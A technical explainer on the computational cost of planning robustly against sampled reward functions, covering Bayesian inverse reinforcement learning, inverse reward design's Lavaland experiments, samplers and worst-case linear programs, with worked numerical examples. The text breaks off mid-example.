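# The computational cost of robust planning over a sampled reward posterior

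## What has to be computed, and how the cost is counted

Robust planning over a reward posterior is a way of choosing actions when the goal is uncertain. A designer gives an agent (a robot or a program that acts) evidence about what she wants, which may be a reward function she wrote by hand, demonstrations of the task, or her preferences between outcomes. This evidence rarely identifies a single goal, so the agent samples many reward functions that fit it and looks for a plan that does tolerably well even if one of the less favorable candidates is correct. This can take a great deal of computation. An alternative that takes less computation is to plan once, with a fixed penalty for disturbing the environment.

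*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function, called the proxy reward, that favours short routes and penalises grass. When deployed, the robot encounters lava, which Alice had not considered. The proxy reward has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that maximises it may drive straight in.

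Alice's test maps had no lava on them. A reward function with a heavy lava penalty would have made the robot drive the same way on those maps as the proxy she wrote, so her choice of proxy is no evidence of how she feels about lava. A robot that reasons like this stays fairly sure that she dislikes grass and quite unsure about lava. We need some notation to state what the robot should do with that uncertainty and how much computation that takes.

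### The quantities involved

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the usual model of acting step by step under chance. It has S states, A actions, a probability P(s,a,s′) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), a distribution p₀ over starting states, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that shrinks the weight of later rewards. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return ρ(π,r) is the expected total reward, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stop the clock after a fixed number of steps instead of discounting, which makes no difference to the argument here.)

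The occupancy measure u(s,a) is the expected number of discounted visits a policy makes to each state-action pair. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, derives the identity on which most of the later methods rest:

ρ(π,r) = Σ u(s,a) r(s,a) = u·r

The return is the inner product of the occupancies and the rewards, so it is linear in each. The possible occupancy measures are exactly the non-negative vectors that satisfy a flow condition: the discounted time spent in each state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it. This set depends on the transition probabilities but not on the reward. Uncertainty about the reward therefore changes only the return of each occupancy measure, whereas uncertainty about the transitions would change which measures are possible.

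Many methods also assume a linear reward. Each state-action pair has a short list of features (on grass, on dirt, at the target), collected in a matrix Φ, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = Φw. The feature counts μ = Φᵀu are the expected discounted totals of each feature under a policy, and the return becomes w·μ. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, point out that the features may be complicated functions of the raw observations, so the assumption is less restrictive than it looks. The features must still capture what the reward depends on.

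The reward posterior P(R | D) is the probability distribution over possible true reward functions R given the evidence D. Agents usually represent it with N samples, R₁ to R_N. Keeping a whole distribution is useful because the same evidence can fit several reward functions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a four-state example in which an expert's behaviour fits a high reward at any one of three states, and observing more of that behaviour would not show which one.

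### Why the average is cheap

The obvious use of a posterior is to maximise expected return over it. Because return is linear in the reward, the expectation passes straight through the inner product:

E[ρ(π,R)] = E[u·R] = u·E[R] = ρ(π, E[R])

The policy with the highest average return over all the samples is also optimal for the average reward. The agent can therefore average its N samples, discard them and plan once. Ramachandran and Amir prove this equivalence by writing the value of a fixed policy as a matrix times the reward vector. They also prove it for expected regret, the expected shortfall against the best policy for the true reward. The best achievable value under each reward does not depend on which policy the agent chooses, so minimising expected regret also means planning with the mean reward.

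Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) still use this result in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They train a network with squared error to predict rewards from observed behaviour, and prove the approach Bayes-optimal in the limit of enough data. Squared-error regression converges on the conditional mean, which is all an agent needs to know about the reward to maximise expected return.

The shortcut discards the uncertainty, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn in their appendix. Suppose, as an invented example, that the robot can reach the target in 4 steps by crossing 2 cells of unknown terrain, or in 10 steps on dirt. Each step has a reward of −1, and three equally likely posterior samples value an unknown cell at an additional +1, 0 and −4. Without discounting, the crossing returns −2, −4 or −12 depending on the sample, and the detour returns −10 under all of them. The crossing averages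 −6, so the robot crosses. Planning with the mean value of −1 per unknown cell gives the same −6 and the same decision, and would do so even if all three samples were −1.

The equivalence assumes that the agent will learn nothing more about the reward while it acts. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an agent that will learn the true reward after some delay, and derives an objective that balances expected reward against the ability to optimise a range of possible rewards later. A robot that expects to learn about the lava in three steps has a reason to wait at the fork, but the mean reward of each cell doesn't reflect that reason. The prospect of learning the reward later is also one way to justify side-effect penalties, since many of them penalise the loss of options.

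### Where caution starts to cost

In maximin planning, the agent chooses the policy that maximises the smallest of u·R₁, …, u·R_N instead of their average. In the invented case, it compares worst cases of −12 and −10 and takes the detour. The minimum of several linear functions is not linear, so the samples can no longer be combined into one reward, and the agent has to plan with all N of them.

The robust planning problem is also not an ordinary MDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that the worst-case reward of a whole trajectory need not break down into a reward for each state, which is what standard planning algorithms work with. An ordinary MDP also always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, but the robust problem may not. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, and one reward sample places a reward of 1 behind the left door while another places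 it behind the right. Always choosing the same door has a worst case of 0, while choosing by coin toss has an expected return of ½ under both samples. A solver that returns one fixed action per state cannot find this better policy.

How much caution is appropriate is a separate question, and it depends on the task. Brown and colleagues contrast a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road with a vacuuming robot that finds an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should treat the object as a hazard, but a vacuuming robot that avoided every new carpet would do its job badly. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average return over the worst fraction of the samples, lies between the mean and the minimum. Over the worst two of the three samples above, the crossing averages −8, which is still better than the detour.

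The same choice arises in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model (a network fitted to people's comparisons of answers) scores each answer, and training pushes the language model towards high scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) treats the score r as a random variable and derives a cautious effective reward, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where β controls how much extra weight low scores receive. The effective reward approaches the mean score when β is very large and the minimum score as β approaches zero.

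### The bill

Getting from the evidence to a cautious policy can take four separate computations. Most of them are measured in planning solves, where one planning solve is the complete solution of a decision problem for one fixed reward function.

Drawing samples from the reward posterior generally requires planning, because the sampler has to work out what behaviour each candidate reward would favour before it can judge how well that reward fits the evidence. Ramachandran and Amir call this "an expensive operation". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose likelihood compares the designer's proxy reward with other proxies the designer could have written, call explicit planning "a bottleneck during inference".

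(b) *The number of samples, N.* The agent can only plan for the worst case among the rewards it has sampled. If the rewards that make lava disastrous have 1% of the posterior probability, 100 independent samples miss all of them about 37% of the time, and 300 miss them about 5% of the time. Samplers that move in small steps from one reward to the next produce correlated samples, so they need more samples to get the same coverage.

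(c) *The robust optimisation itself* is a larger linear program than the one for ordinary planning if the environment is small and known. In a large environment, it is some modified form of training.

(d) *Reward evaluations during training.* An agent that learns by trial and error has to score its experience under every reward sample it has kept. This adds little computation when the reward is linear, since each step needs only N short inner products, but it takes N forward passes per step when each sample is a large neural network.

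A fixed side-effect penalty avoids nearly all of this computation. The designer replaces r(s,a) with r(s,a) − λd(s,a), where d measures how far an action changes the environment or closes off options, and λ is a number she picks. The agent then solves one planning problem with the changed reward, though computing some choices of d requires additional planning. This method provides no posterior, and the penalty keeps the robot off the lava only if crossing lava raises d by enough.

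| Method | (a) Solves to draw samples | (b) Samples carried into planning | (c) Final computation | (d) Rewards scored per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy taken literally | none | none | one planning solve | 1 |
| Fixed side-effect penalty | none | none | one planning solve, changed reward | 1, plus the penalty |
| Mean of the posterior | usually many | none, after averaging | one planning solve | 1 if the reward is linear |
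| Maximin over the posterior | usually many | N | one robust optimisation | N |

Planning with the mean thus requires drawing the samples but doesn't make the agent cautious. Once the samples are drawn (a), protecting the agent from lava takes only the extra computation that robust planning needs in (b), (c) and (d), which may be modest in a small environment.

### What one planning solve costs

For a small environment with known transition probabilities the standard method is value iteration. It keeps an estimate v(s) of the best return obtainable from each state, and improves all the estimates in repeated sweeps:

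v(s) ← max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s,a,s′) v(s′) ]

Each sweep visits S states, tries A actions in each, and sums over up to S successor states, so it takes on the order of S²A operations. On a ten-by-ten grid with four possible moves, that is 40,000 operations. This count assumes dense transitions, meaning that any state might follow any other. On a real grid, each move leads to only one or two neighbouring cells, and the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that such sparsity makes the sweeps faster.

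The number of sweeps depends mainly on how far ahead the agent has to look. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Grand-Clément's bound for getting the estimates within ε of the truth is about 1/(1−γ) · log(c/(ε(1−γ))) sweeps, where c is the size of the first update. With c = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 153 sweeps at γ = 0.95 and 922 at γ = 0.99. Reducing ε adds few sweeps compared with lengthening the horizon, because ε appears only inside the logarithm.

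Some problems do make value iteration take more sweeps as the horizon grows, so the dependence on the horizon is not just an artifact of the proof. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) constructs a three-state problem in which one action leads to a penalty of 1 at every later step, while the other incurs a single immediate penalty slightly smaller than the discounted total of those later ones. Value iteration adds one later penalty to its estimate per sweep, so it prefers the wrong action until the running total exceeds the immediate penalty. At γ = 0.99, this takes 458 sweeps.

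Policy iteration is another solver, which alternates between evaluating a policy exactly and improving it. Each evaluation takes on the order of S³ operations by ordinary Gaussian elimination. Policy iteration tends to need fewer rounds, but each round takes more computation. Linear programming finds the best occupancy measure directly, and its formulation is the one extended later to handle worst cases.

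None of this takes much computation on a hundred-cell grid. At γ = 0.95, a planning solve by value iteration takes roughly 6 million operations, even with dense transitions. A sampler that needs 10,000 such solves uses about 61 billion operations, which an ordinary desktop computer can finish in minutes.

These counts are polynomial in the number of states, S, and they assume that the states can be listed. A robot that sees through a camera has no such list to sweep over. Littman and colleagues point out that when a handful of variables describes the environment, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so an efficient algorithm would have to run in time polynomial in the *logarithm* of S. Forty on-off switches, for example, have about a trillion possible states.

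The planning solve then becomes a full reinforcement-learning run. The agent acts in the environment or a simulator, collects trajectories, and adjusts a policy network until the return stops improving. The result is approximate, and the amount of computation now depends on how many steps of experience the training takes, not on S²A. If one run takes an hour, the sampler that took minutes on the grid takes 10,000 hours, or about fourteen months on a single machine, before robust planning begins.

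## Sampling reward functions with a planner inside the loop, 2007–2017

Early samplers of the reward posterior work in a loop. They propose a reward, plan for it, then use the plan to score the proposal, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. Planning takes nearly all of the computation.

### Scoring a reward against an expert's actions

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts from a record of an expert at work: in state s₁ she took action a₁, in state s₂ action a₂, and so on. The method assumes that she is trying to maximise her total reward and that her policy doesn't change over time, but it allows for mistakes. The size of a mistake depends on the optimal Q-value, Q*(s,a,R), which is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally for reward R from then on. The probability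 of each action is

P(a | s,R) = exp(α Q*(s,a,R)) / Σ_b exp(α Q*(s,b,R))

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s. This is a Boltzmann distribution, and α expresses confidence in the expert. If one of two actions is better by 1 unit of return, an expert with α = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and an expert with α = 10 almost always does.

The likelihood of the whole record is the product of these probabilities, and multiplying it by a prior over rewards gives the posterior, up to a constant. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone with no opinion, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior where most states probably have negligible reward. The choice matters for robust planning because the expert's actions barely constrain the reward in states she never goes near. The posterior there stays close to the prior, so much of a worst-case planner's caution about those states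 comes from the prior.

Everything in the likelihood is simple arithmetic except Q*, which requires solving a planning problem. One solve gives the Q-values for every state and action, so a longer record of the expert's behavior adds almost no computation, but each new candidate reward requires another full solve.

The sum in the denominator also depends on R, although Ramachandran and Amir absorb it into an overall constant. Without the sum, a reward function would look more probable if 1 were added to the reward of every state, because this raises every Q-value by 1/(1−γ), even though it leaves the expert's best actions unchanged. Michini (2013) writes the sum out in full in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*. It has one term per action, so it takes little computation once the planner has produced the Q-values.

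### The walk, and what each step costs

Nobody can draw samples from this posterior directly, so Ramachandran and Amir use Markov chain Monte Carlo. The sampler holds one reward function R at a time. It proposes a neighbour R′, which in their version differs from R by a small fixed amount δ at a single state, and moves there with probability

min{ 1, P(R′ | D) / P(R | D) }

If the chain doesn't move, it counts R again. Over a long run, the share of steps the chain spends at each reward approaches that reward's posterior probability. The rule uses only a ratio, so the sampler doesn't have to compute the constant that makes the posterior sum to 1.

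The acceptance test requires the likelihood of the proposed reward function R′, and computing that likelihood requires a planning solve for R′. The solve comes before the decision to accept or reject, so a rejected proposal takes as much computation as an accepted one.

The samples that reach the robust planner are only a fraction of the steps. The first stretch of the chain still depends on its arbitrary starting point, so users discard it as burn-in, and successive steps are nearly identical, so they often keep only some of the rest. Take a chain that discards its first 500 steps and then keeps every fifth. To deliver 2,000 samples it has to run for

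500 + 5 × 2,000 = 10,500 steps

and each step takes one planning solve, or a little over five solves per sample kept. On the hundred-cell grid from the previous section, at about 6.1 million operations per solve, the total is about 64 billion operations.

It is harder to determine how long the chain should run. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior, and with the largest reward shrinking in proportion to 1/S, where S is the number of states, the chain comes within ε of the posterior after on the order of S² log(1/ε) steps. Polynomial bounds are rarely proved for Markov chains, but the constant in this one contains a factor of exp(4αS·R_max/(1−γ)), where R_max is the largest allowed reward. With α = 1, S·R_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, that factor is exp(80), or about 5.5 × 10³⁴. The theorem therefore shows how the number of steps grows with S but gives no usable step count for any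 particular problem.

The experiments also provide limited evidence that the sampler is suitable for robust planning. Ramachandran and Amir ran it on random problems of 10 to 1,000 states and recovered rewards and policies better than an earlier method that returns a single reward. They compared the posterior with the true distribution of rewards only on small problems (their example has 16 states), where the two matched closely. This limitation matters because planning for the worst case depends on the edges of the posterior, where planning with the mean reward can tolerate poor sampling.

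In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) consider solving the planning problem the most serious obstacle in large environments. They point out that training a deep Q-network easily takes hours, and that a sampler would have to repeat the training thousands of times. The S² bound doesn't help either, because it doesn't cover infinite state spaces.

### Cheaper solves and fewer steps

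Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, already reduced the computation in a typical step by keeping the optimal policy for the current reward along with the reward. When it proposes a new reward R′, it first checks whether the old policy is still optimal. A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so PolicyWalk can update the policy's Q-values without planning, then look for any action with a higher Q-value than the policy's choice. If there is none, the updated Q-values are optimal for R′.

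If the right matrix is stored, this check takes about as much computation as one sweep of value iteration. On the hundred-cell grid, that is 40,000 operations instead of 6 million. If some action beats the old policy, the sampler runs policy iteration starting from that policy, which usually takes only a few rounds because the new optimum is close to it. The 10,500 solves above are therefore an upper limit, and many of them may take almost no computation.

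A small δ leaves the policy unchanged at most steps, but the chain needs more steps to cover the same range of rewards. Checking that the old policy is still the best also requires a list of states and known transition probabilities. An agent with a policy network can start training from its old policy, but it cannot confirm with as little computation that this policy is still the best.

Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to shorten the chain instead. They thought it naive to infer rewards over the whole state space from demonstrations that cover a small part of it. Michini's example is a 15-by-15 grid (225 states) divided into five rooms, where a simulated expert gives 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The original sampler took about 600 steps to settle and solved a planning problem at each one. Its policy then disagreed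 with about 500 of the expert's 5,000 actions.

Part of the problem was that the sampler kept adjusting rewards in rooms the expert never entered. Such changes hardly affect the likelihood, so the sampler nearly always accepts them, and these rewards keep drifting. Michini adds a relevance function, which makes the sampler propose changes mostly at states similar to those the expert visited. He also adds a cooling schedule, which raises the acceptance ratio to a power that starts at 25 and grows, so that the chain concentrates on the most probable rewards. Cooling alone made the policy settle about three times faster, and the two together made it settle about ten times faster, with roughly half as many disagreements.

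These are good results for Michini's aim of imitating an expert, but a robust planner could not safely use either technique. The wandering rewards represent real uncertainty about how the expert values the other rooms. Michini's version starts every state at the prior's most probable reward and seldom changes the irrelevant ones. In Alice's case, nearly every sample would then assign lava the same unremarkable value, and the worst case over the samples would not reflect the possibility that lava is dangerous. Cooling removes the tail more directly, because at a power of 25 the sampler accepts a move to a reward half as probable as the current one only about 3 times in 100 million.

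The 600-step figure is misleading for the same reason. Each step changes one state's reward, so 600 steps over 225 states average fewer than three proposals per state. The policy can settle in that time, but the chain cannot have explored the range of plausible rewards at each state.

### Treating the proxy reward as evidence

Alice gives her robot a reward function and no demonstrations. Inverse reward design needs a model of how she came to write that particular proxy, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she tends to choose proxies that produce good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind. Let w be the weights of a candidate true reward, and let μ̃ be the feature counts of the behaviour that her proxy w̃ produces in the training environment. The probability that she writes w̃ if w is what she wants is

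P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·μ̃) / Z(w), where Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·μ(v)) dv

Here v ranges over every proxy she could have written, μ(v) is the vector of feature counts that v would have produced, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Multiplying by the prior P(w) gives the posterior.

The numerator takes little computation because the robot plans only once, with Alice's proxy, to find μ̃, and then computes one inner product for each candidate. This is an advantage over learning from demonstrations, where the corresponding term requires solving a planning problem for each candidate. Z(w) is much harder to compute because it requires planning for every possible proxy.

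The robot can't drop Z(w), as an invented example shows. The training map offers two routes to the target. The short one takes 4 steps and crosses 2 cells of grass, and the long one takes 6 steps on dirt. Half of all possible proxies lead to each route, β is 1, and Alice's proxy leads to the long one. There are two candidates for her true reward. Under the first, each step subtracts 1 and each grass cell subtracts a further 3, so the short route scores −10 and the long route −6. Under the second, each step subtracts 1 and grass subtracts nothing, so the short route scores −4 and the long route −6.

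Both candidates give the long route −6, so their numerators are equal, and a robot that used only the numerators would learn nothing about grass. Z(w) also includes the route the designer passed up. A designer who dislikes grass would write a proxy for the long route 98% of the time, compared with 12% for one who doesn't mind it, so the evidence favours the first candidate by about 8 to 1. Neither route has lava on it, so giving lava a weight of −100 in either candidate changes none of these numbers, and the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior.

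Statisticians call a posterior like this doubly intractable. An ordinary posterior has one normalizing constant that is too hard to compute, but Markov chain Monte Carlo does not need it because it cancels in the acceptance ratio. Z(w) does not cancel because its value differs for each candidate w. The sampler therefore has to evaluate an integral at every step, which requires solving a planning problem for each point in the integral.

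### Sampling the proxies

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. The one they call Sample-Z replaces the integral with a sum over K randomly chosen proxies, with one further term for the candidate itself:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·μ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·μᵢ)

The vector μᵢ holds the feature counts from planning with the i-th proxy, and μ_w those from planning with the candidate w.

With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 proxies, the sums contain a million terms. The behaviour that a proxy produces doesn't depend on which candidate the robot is evaluating, so the robot can plan once for each proxy, store the feature counts, and use them for every candidate. This takes 1,000 solves for the proxies, 1,000 for the candidates and one for Alice's own proxy, or 2,001 in all, instead of the million needed to plan separately for every term. The robot must still compute a million inner products, but with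 50 features they take about 50 million multiplications, as much computation as eight more solves on the hundred-cell grid.

Half of these solves come from the candidates' own terms, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included because they found them helpful. They probably help because a random set of proxies may contain none whose behaviour scores well under a particular w, especially when there are many features. The sum is then far too small, which makes w look far too probable. No behaviour scores higher under w than the behaviour that is optimal for w, so adding its term keeps the estimated probability from exceeding 1.

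The paper prints the candidate's term as w·μ_w, without the exponential or the β, which is almost certainly a mistake. In the two-route example with 1,000 proxies, the printed version would give the grass-averse candidate a normalising constant of about −4.7, and so a negative probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that adding a fixed vector to all the feature counts leaves the exact posterior unchanged, and the printed version would break this property. With the exponential, such a shift multiplies the numerator and every term of the sum by the same factor, which cancels.

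Sharing proxies saves less when the candidates come from a Markov chain, because every proposal is a new candidate that needs its own solve. With Sample-Z, the 10,500-step chain would need 11,501 solves, about 10% more than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning needs for a chain of the same length. A robot could instead use one set of 1,000 weight vectors as both candidates and proxies and need only 1,001 solves. But it could then consider only the rewards in that set, and 1,000 random vectors cover a 50-dimensional space very sparsely.

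### Integrating over trajectories

The other approximation, MaxEnt-Z, drops the alternative proxies and integrates over the trajectories that the robot could follow in the training environment:

Z(w) = ( ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ )^β

where φ(ξ) is the vector of feature totals along trajectory ξ. It comes from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method that treats a trajectory as exponentially more likely the higher its reward.

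The sum over trajectories in this integral can be computed step by step, as in ordinary planning. Listing every trajectory would be impractical, since a robot with four moves has about a trillion possible 20-step sequences. Instead, the robot works backwards from the last step. At each state, it combines the values of the actions with a "soft" maximum, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, where ordinary value iteration would take the largest value. The value at the starting state is the logarithm of the whole sum. When moves are deterministic, a hundred-cell grid takes 100 states × 4 actions × 20 steps, or 8,000 updates.

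Each candidate needs one soft-planning pass, and the robot plans once more to find μ̃. For 1,000 candidates, this is about half the planning that Sample-Z requires. Each pass also takes slightly less computation, because the robot doesn't have to run the resulting policy forward to collect its feature counts.

In exchange, MaxEnt-Z solves a slightly different inference problem. In effect, it runs inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had given β demonstrations with feature counts μ̃. The exact model compares her proxy with other proxies, each of which would have produced reasonably purposeful behaviour, whereas MaxEnt-Z compares the behaviour her proxy produces with every possible trajectory, including aimless wandering that hardly any proxy would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not consider this a problem, because they view a proxy as only a statement about which behaviour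 is good in the training environment.

All of this planning takes place in the training environment. The robot can reuse its samples on any number of new maps, repeating only the final robust planning for each one. But if Alice designed her proxy for several training maps, the robot has to plan on each of them, so the number of solves grows in proportion to the number of training maps.

### Lavaland

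Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both approximations in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot enters a lava cell, comparing a robot that takes the proxy literally with robots that infer a posterior and then plan cautiously against samples from it.

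In the two simpler versions, the robot has features that identify the terrain. The first is Alice's problem, described earlier, in which there is a lava feature but her training map gives no evidence about its weight. The second has two sensors that agree about every cell during training. On the test map, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target, so a robot that relies on the wrong sensor heads for the lava. The posterior doesn't settle which sensor Alice meant to reward, so cautious planning sends the robot to the cell that both sensors identify as the target.

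The harder versions have no lava feature. Each cell instead produces a vector of 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depends on its terrain. Alice values the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and has forgotten that lava might exist. In one version, she turns these values into a proxy by linear regression on 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. In the other, she trains a classifier to recognise the three terrains and attaches her values to its output.

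Inference with cautious planning reduced both kinds of failure in the simpler versions. The results were much the same with the regression proxy, even though no single feature stood for lava. The classifier version was much harder for every method. A classifier with only three terrain classes has to label lava as one of them, and there is a fair chance it will label at least one lava cell as the target. The inference is also harder, because the robot has to find a reward that is linear in the raw numbers and explains behaviour planned on the classifier's labels.

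The experiment provides limited evidence about computational cost. The paper reports neither running times nor the number of rewards sampled, and the grid is too small to show how much computation planning can require. The paper compares the method only with planning on the literal proxy, so the results don't show whether a fixed side-effect penalty would have kept the robot off the lava with a single planning solve. The experiment also had no human designer. The program picked the proxy at random in the simpler versions and used the fixed values above in the harder ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list studies with people as future work, along with agent models that plan only approximately. They hope these models will relieve the planning bottleneck and let the method scale to complex environments.

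### Asking the designer again

They also hope that the robot will use its posterior to decide when to ask the designer questions, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good things as well as lava. Each answer changes the posterior, and the amount of computation needed to update it depends on what the robot has stored.

If Alice writes a second proxy for the same training map, a robot using Sample-Z with a fixed set of candidates needs only one more solve. It already has the feature counts for the other proxies and candidates, so the remaining work is arithmetic. If she writes the second proxy for a different map, the robot can't reuse those counts and needs another 2,001 solves. Ten proxies, each for a different map, would take about 20,000 solves.

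In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner receives demonstrations instead of proxies, and after each new one it reruns its Markov chain sampler from scratch on all the demonstrations so far. The runs are short, with 100 warm-up steps followed by 200 to 1,000 more depending on the environment, but 20 rounds add up to between 6,000 and 22,000 steps. In one environment the sampler is still PolicyWalk, which Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007. Where every state has its own random reward, the learner uses a faster sampler that proposes Q-values and derives the reward from them, so it never has to plan.

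## Worst-case planning as a linear program, 2007–2010

A robot with N sampled rewards has to find the policy whose return is highest under the worst of them. Value iteration does not solve this problem because it keeps a single best return for each state, which is enough only when the best way to continue does not depend on the reward the robot has already collected.

In an invented example, a robot takes a north or south corridor to a junction, then turns left or right. There is no discounting, and the choices have the following values under two sampled rewards.

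| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| North corridor | 5 | 0 |
| South corridor | 0 | 5 |
| Left turn | 4 | 0 |
| Right turn | 0 | 4 |

After the north corridor the robot should turn right, which gives totals of 5 and 4 under the two sampled rewards, because turning left gives 9 and 0. After the south corridor it should turn left, for totals of 4 and 5. The junction is the same state either way, and value iteration works backwards from the end, so it has to fix the turn without taking the corridor into account. Neither sample is the right one to plan with at that point, because which reward is worst depends on the whole policy.

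Taking the smaller of the two rewards inside every update would restore an ordinary planning problem, but it would also let the worst reward change from one step to the next. In the example, every corridor and every turn would be worth 0, so the robot would have no reason to prefer any of them.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in 2009, remark that maximin planning problems can be solved stage by stage. That is true of the rewards in their experiments, where each state-action pair has its own independent upper and lower bounds. Because occupancies are never negative, the worst case there sets every reward to its lower bound, and a single planning solve with those bounds finds the maximin policy. Posterior samples rarely have this form. A sample that gives lava a low reward may give grass a high one, so there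 may be no single sample with the lowest reward everywhere.

### Choosing the occupancies directly

The remedy is to choose the policy's occupancy measure u instead of computing values state by state. Return is linear in u, so the worst-case return is the smallest of N linear functions. Maximising it becomes a linear program with the help of one extra variable, t, which may not exceed the return under any sample:

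maximise t

subject to r_i·u ≥ t for every sample i

Σ_a (I − γP_aᵀ) u_a = p₀

u ≥ 0

Here r_i is the i-th sampled reward. The solver raises t until it meets the smallest of the N returns, so at the solution t is the worst-case return. The equation is the flow condition in matrix form: u_a lists the occupancies of action a in each state, P_a holds the transition probabilities for that action, and I is the identity matrix. For a single state s it reads

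Σ_a u(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s′,a′,s) u(s′,a′)

where the sum on the right runs over every state s′ and action a′ that could lead to s.

The robot turns the solution into a policy by normalising the occupancies in each state:

π(a | s) = u(s,a) / Σ_b u(s,b)

Syed, Bowling and Schapire prove in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008) that u is then exactly the occupancy measure of π. For a fixed π, the occupancies must satisfy a square system of linear equations, and u satisfies that system by construction. Because γ is below 1, the system has only one solution, so u must equal the occupancy measure. In a state the policy never visits, the formula divides zero by zero, and the robot's choice of action there doesn't affect the program's objective. If the robot ends up in such a state because its map was wrong, the solution doesn't specify what it should do.

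The policy has no memory, but it doesn't need one in the junction example. Suppose the robot picks each corridor half the time and then turns each way half the time, whichever corridor it took. Its expected total is 4.5 under both samples, which is better than the 4 it can guarantee by fixing a corridor and the turn that suits it. The totals under the two samples add up to 9 for every policy, so no policy can guarantee more than 4.5, even with a memory.

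Syed and colleagues wrote the program for apprenticeship learning, in which an agent watches an expert and tries to do at least as well. They assume that the true reward is a weighted average of k known reward functions, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Their version subtracts the expert's return from each reward row, so the agent maximizes its worst-case margin over the expert. Setting the expert's returns to zero and using the N posterior samples as the known rewards gives the program above. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues refer readers to it for planning against the worst sample over a whole trajectory.

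The robot's guarantee for its sampled rewards also holds for every weighted average of them, but not for other rewards. A policy's return under a weighted average of the samples is the same weighted average of its returns under each sample, so it is never below the smallest of those returns.

### How large the program is

The program has SA + 1 variables, S equalities and N inequalities, plus the constraint that occupancies are nonnegative. The hundred-cell grid with four moves and 2,000 samples gives 401 variables, 100 equalities and 2,000 inequalities. Most of the storage goes to the reward rows, which contain up to N·SA numbers, or 800,000 here. A grid of 256 by 256 cells would need about 524 million, or 4.2 gigabytes at 8 bytes each.

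If the reward is linear in k features, the rows can be much shorter. The program gains k variables for the feature counts μ and k equations, μ = Φᵀu, that link them to the occupancies. Each reward row becomes w_i·μ ≥ t, where w_i is the i-th sampled weight vector, so the N rows have N·k entries for the features. With 50 features and 2,000 samples, that is 100,000 entries on a grid of any size. The linking equations add up to k·SA more, which is 20,000 on the small grid and 13 million on the large one. The large program shrinks by a factor of about 40 because there are many more samples than features. With fewer samples than features, the longer rows would be the better choice.

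Syed and colleagues give n³·⁵ as the typical worst-case running time of a solver on a problem with n variables and constraints. At that rate, quadrupling the number of states would multiply the time by up to 128. The time rose much more slowly in their experiments, which used square grids divided into regions, with one known reward function per region, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. With 64 regions, solving took 31 seconds on a 64 by 64 grid, 80 seconds on a 128 by 128 grid, and 589 seconds on a 256 by 256 grid. They ran everything on an ordinary desktop computer with a Matlab package, so the ratios are more informative today than the absolute times.

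Adding rewards seemed to take almost no extra time. On a 48-by-48 grid, the linear program took 8.6 seconds to solve with 64 rewards and 11.1 seconds with 2,304. Syed and colleagues suggest that extra constraints can make a linear program easier to solve. But each of their rewards was nonzero only in its own region of the grid, and the regions didn't overlap, so the reward rows together had one nonzero entry per state-action pair however many regions there were. A reward sampled from a posterior is usually nonzero for every pair. With 2,304 such rewards, the rows would have about 21 million nonzero entries instead of 9,000, so there is little reason to expect the solve time to stay nearly flat.

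A robot can avoid loading all the rows at once. It solves the program with a few samples, computes the resulting policy's return under all N, adds the sample with the lowest return, and repeats until the worst return over all N equals t. Finding the lowest-return sample takes N inner products and no planning. Regan and Boutilier used the same kind of scheme for a harder objective and found that it converged quickly, with relatively few constraints.

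### Two routes and a coin

A robot at a fork can take route A, which returns 8 under reward 1 and −4 under reward 2, or route B, which returns 2 and 6. Route A guarantees −4 and route B guarantees 2. With u_A and u_B as the probabilities of the two routes, the linear program is

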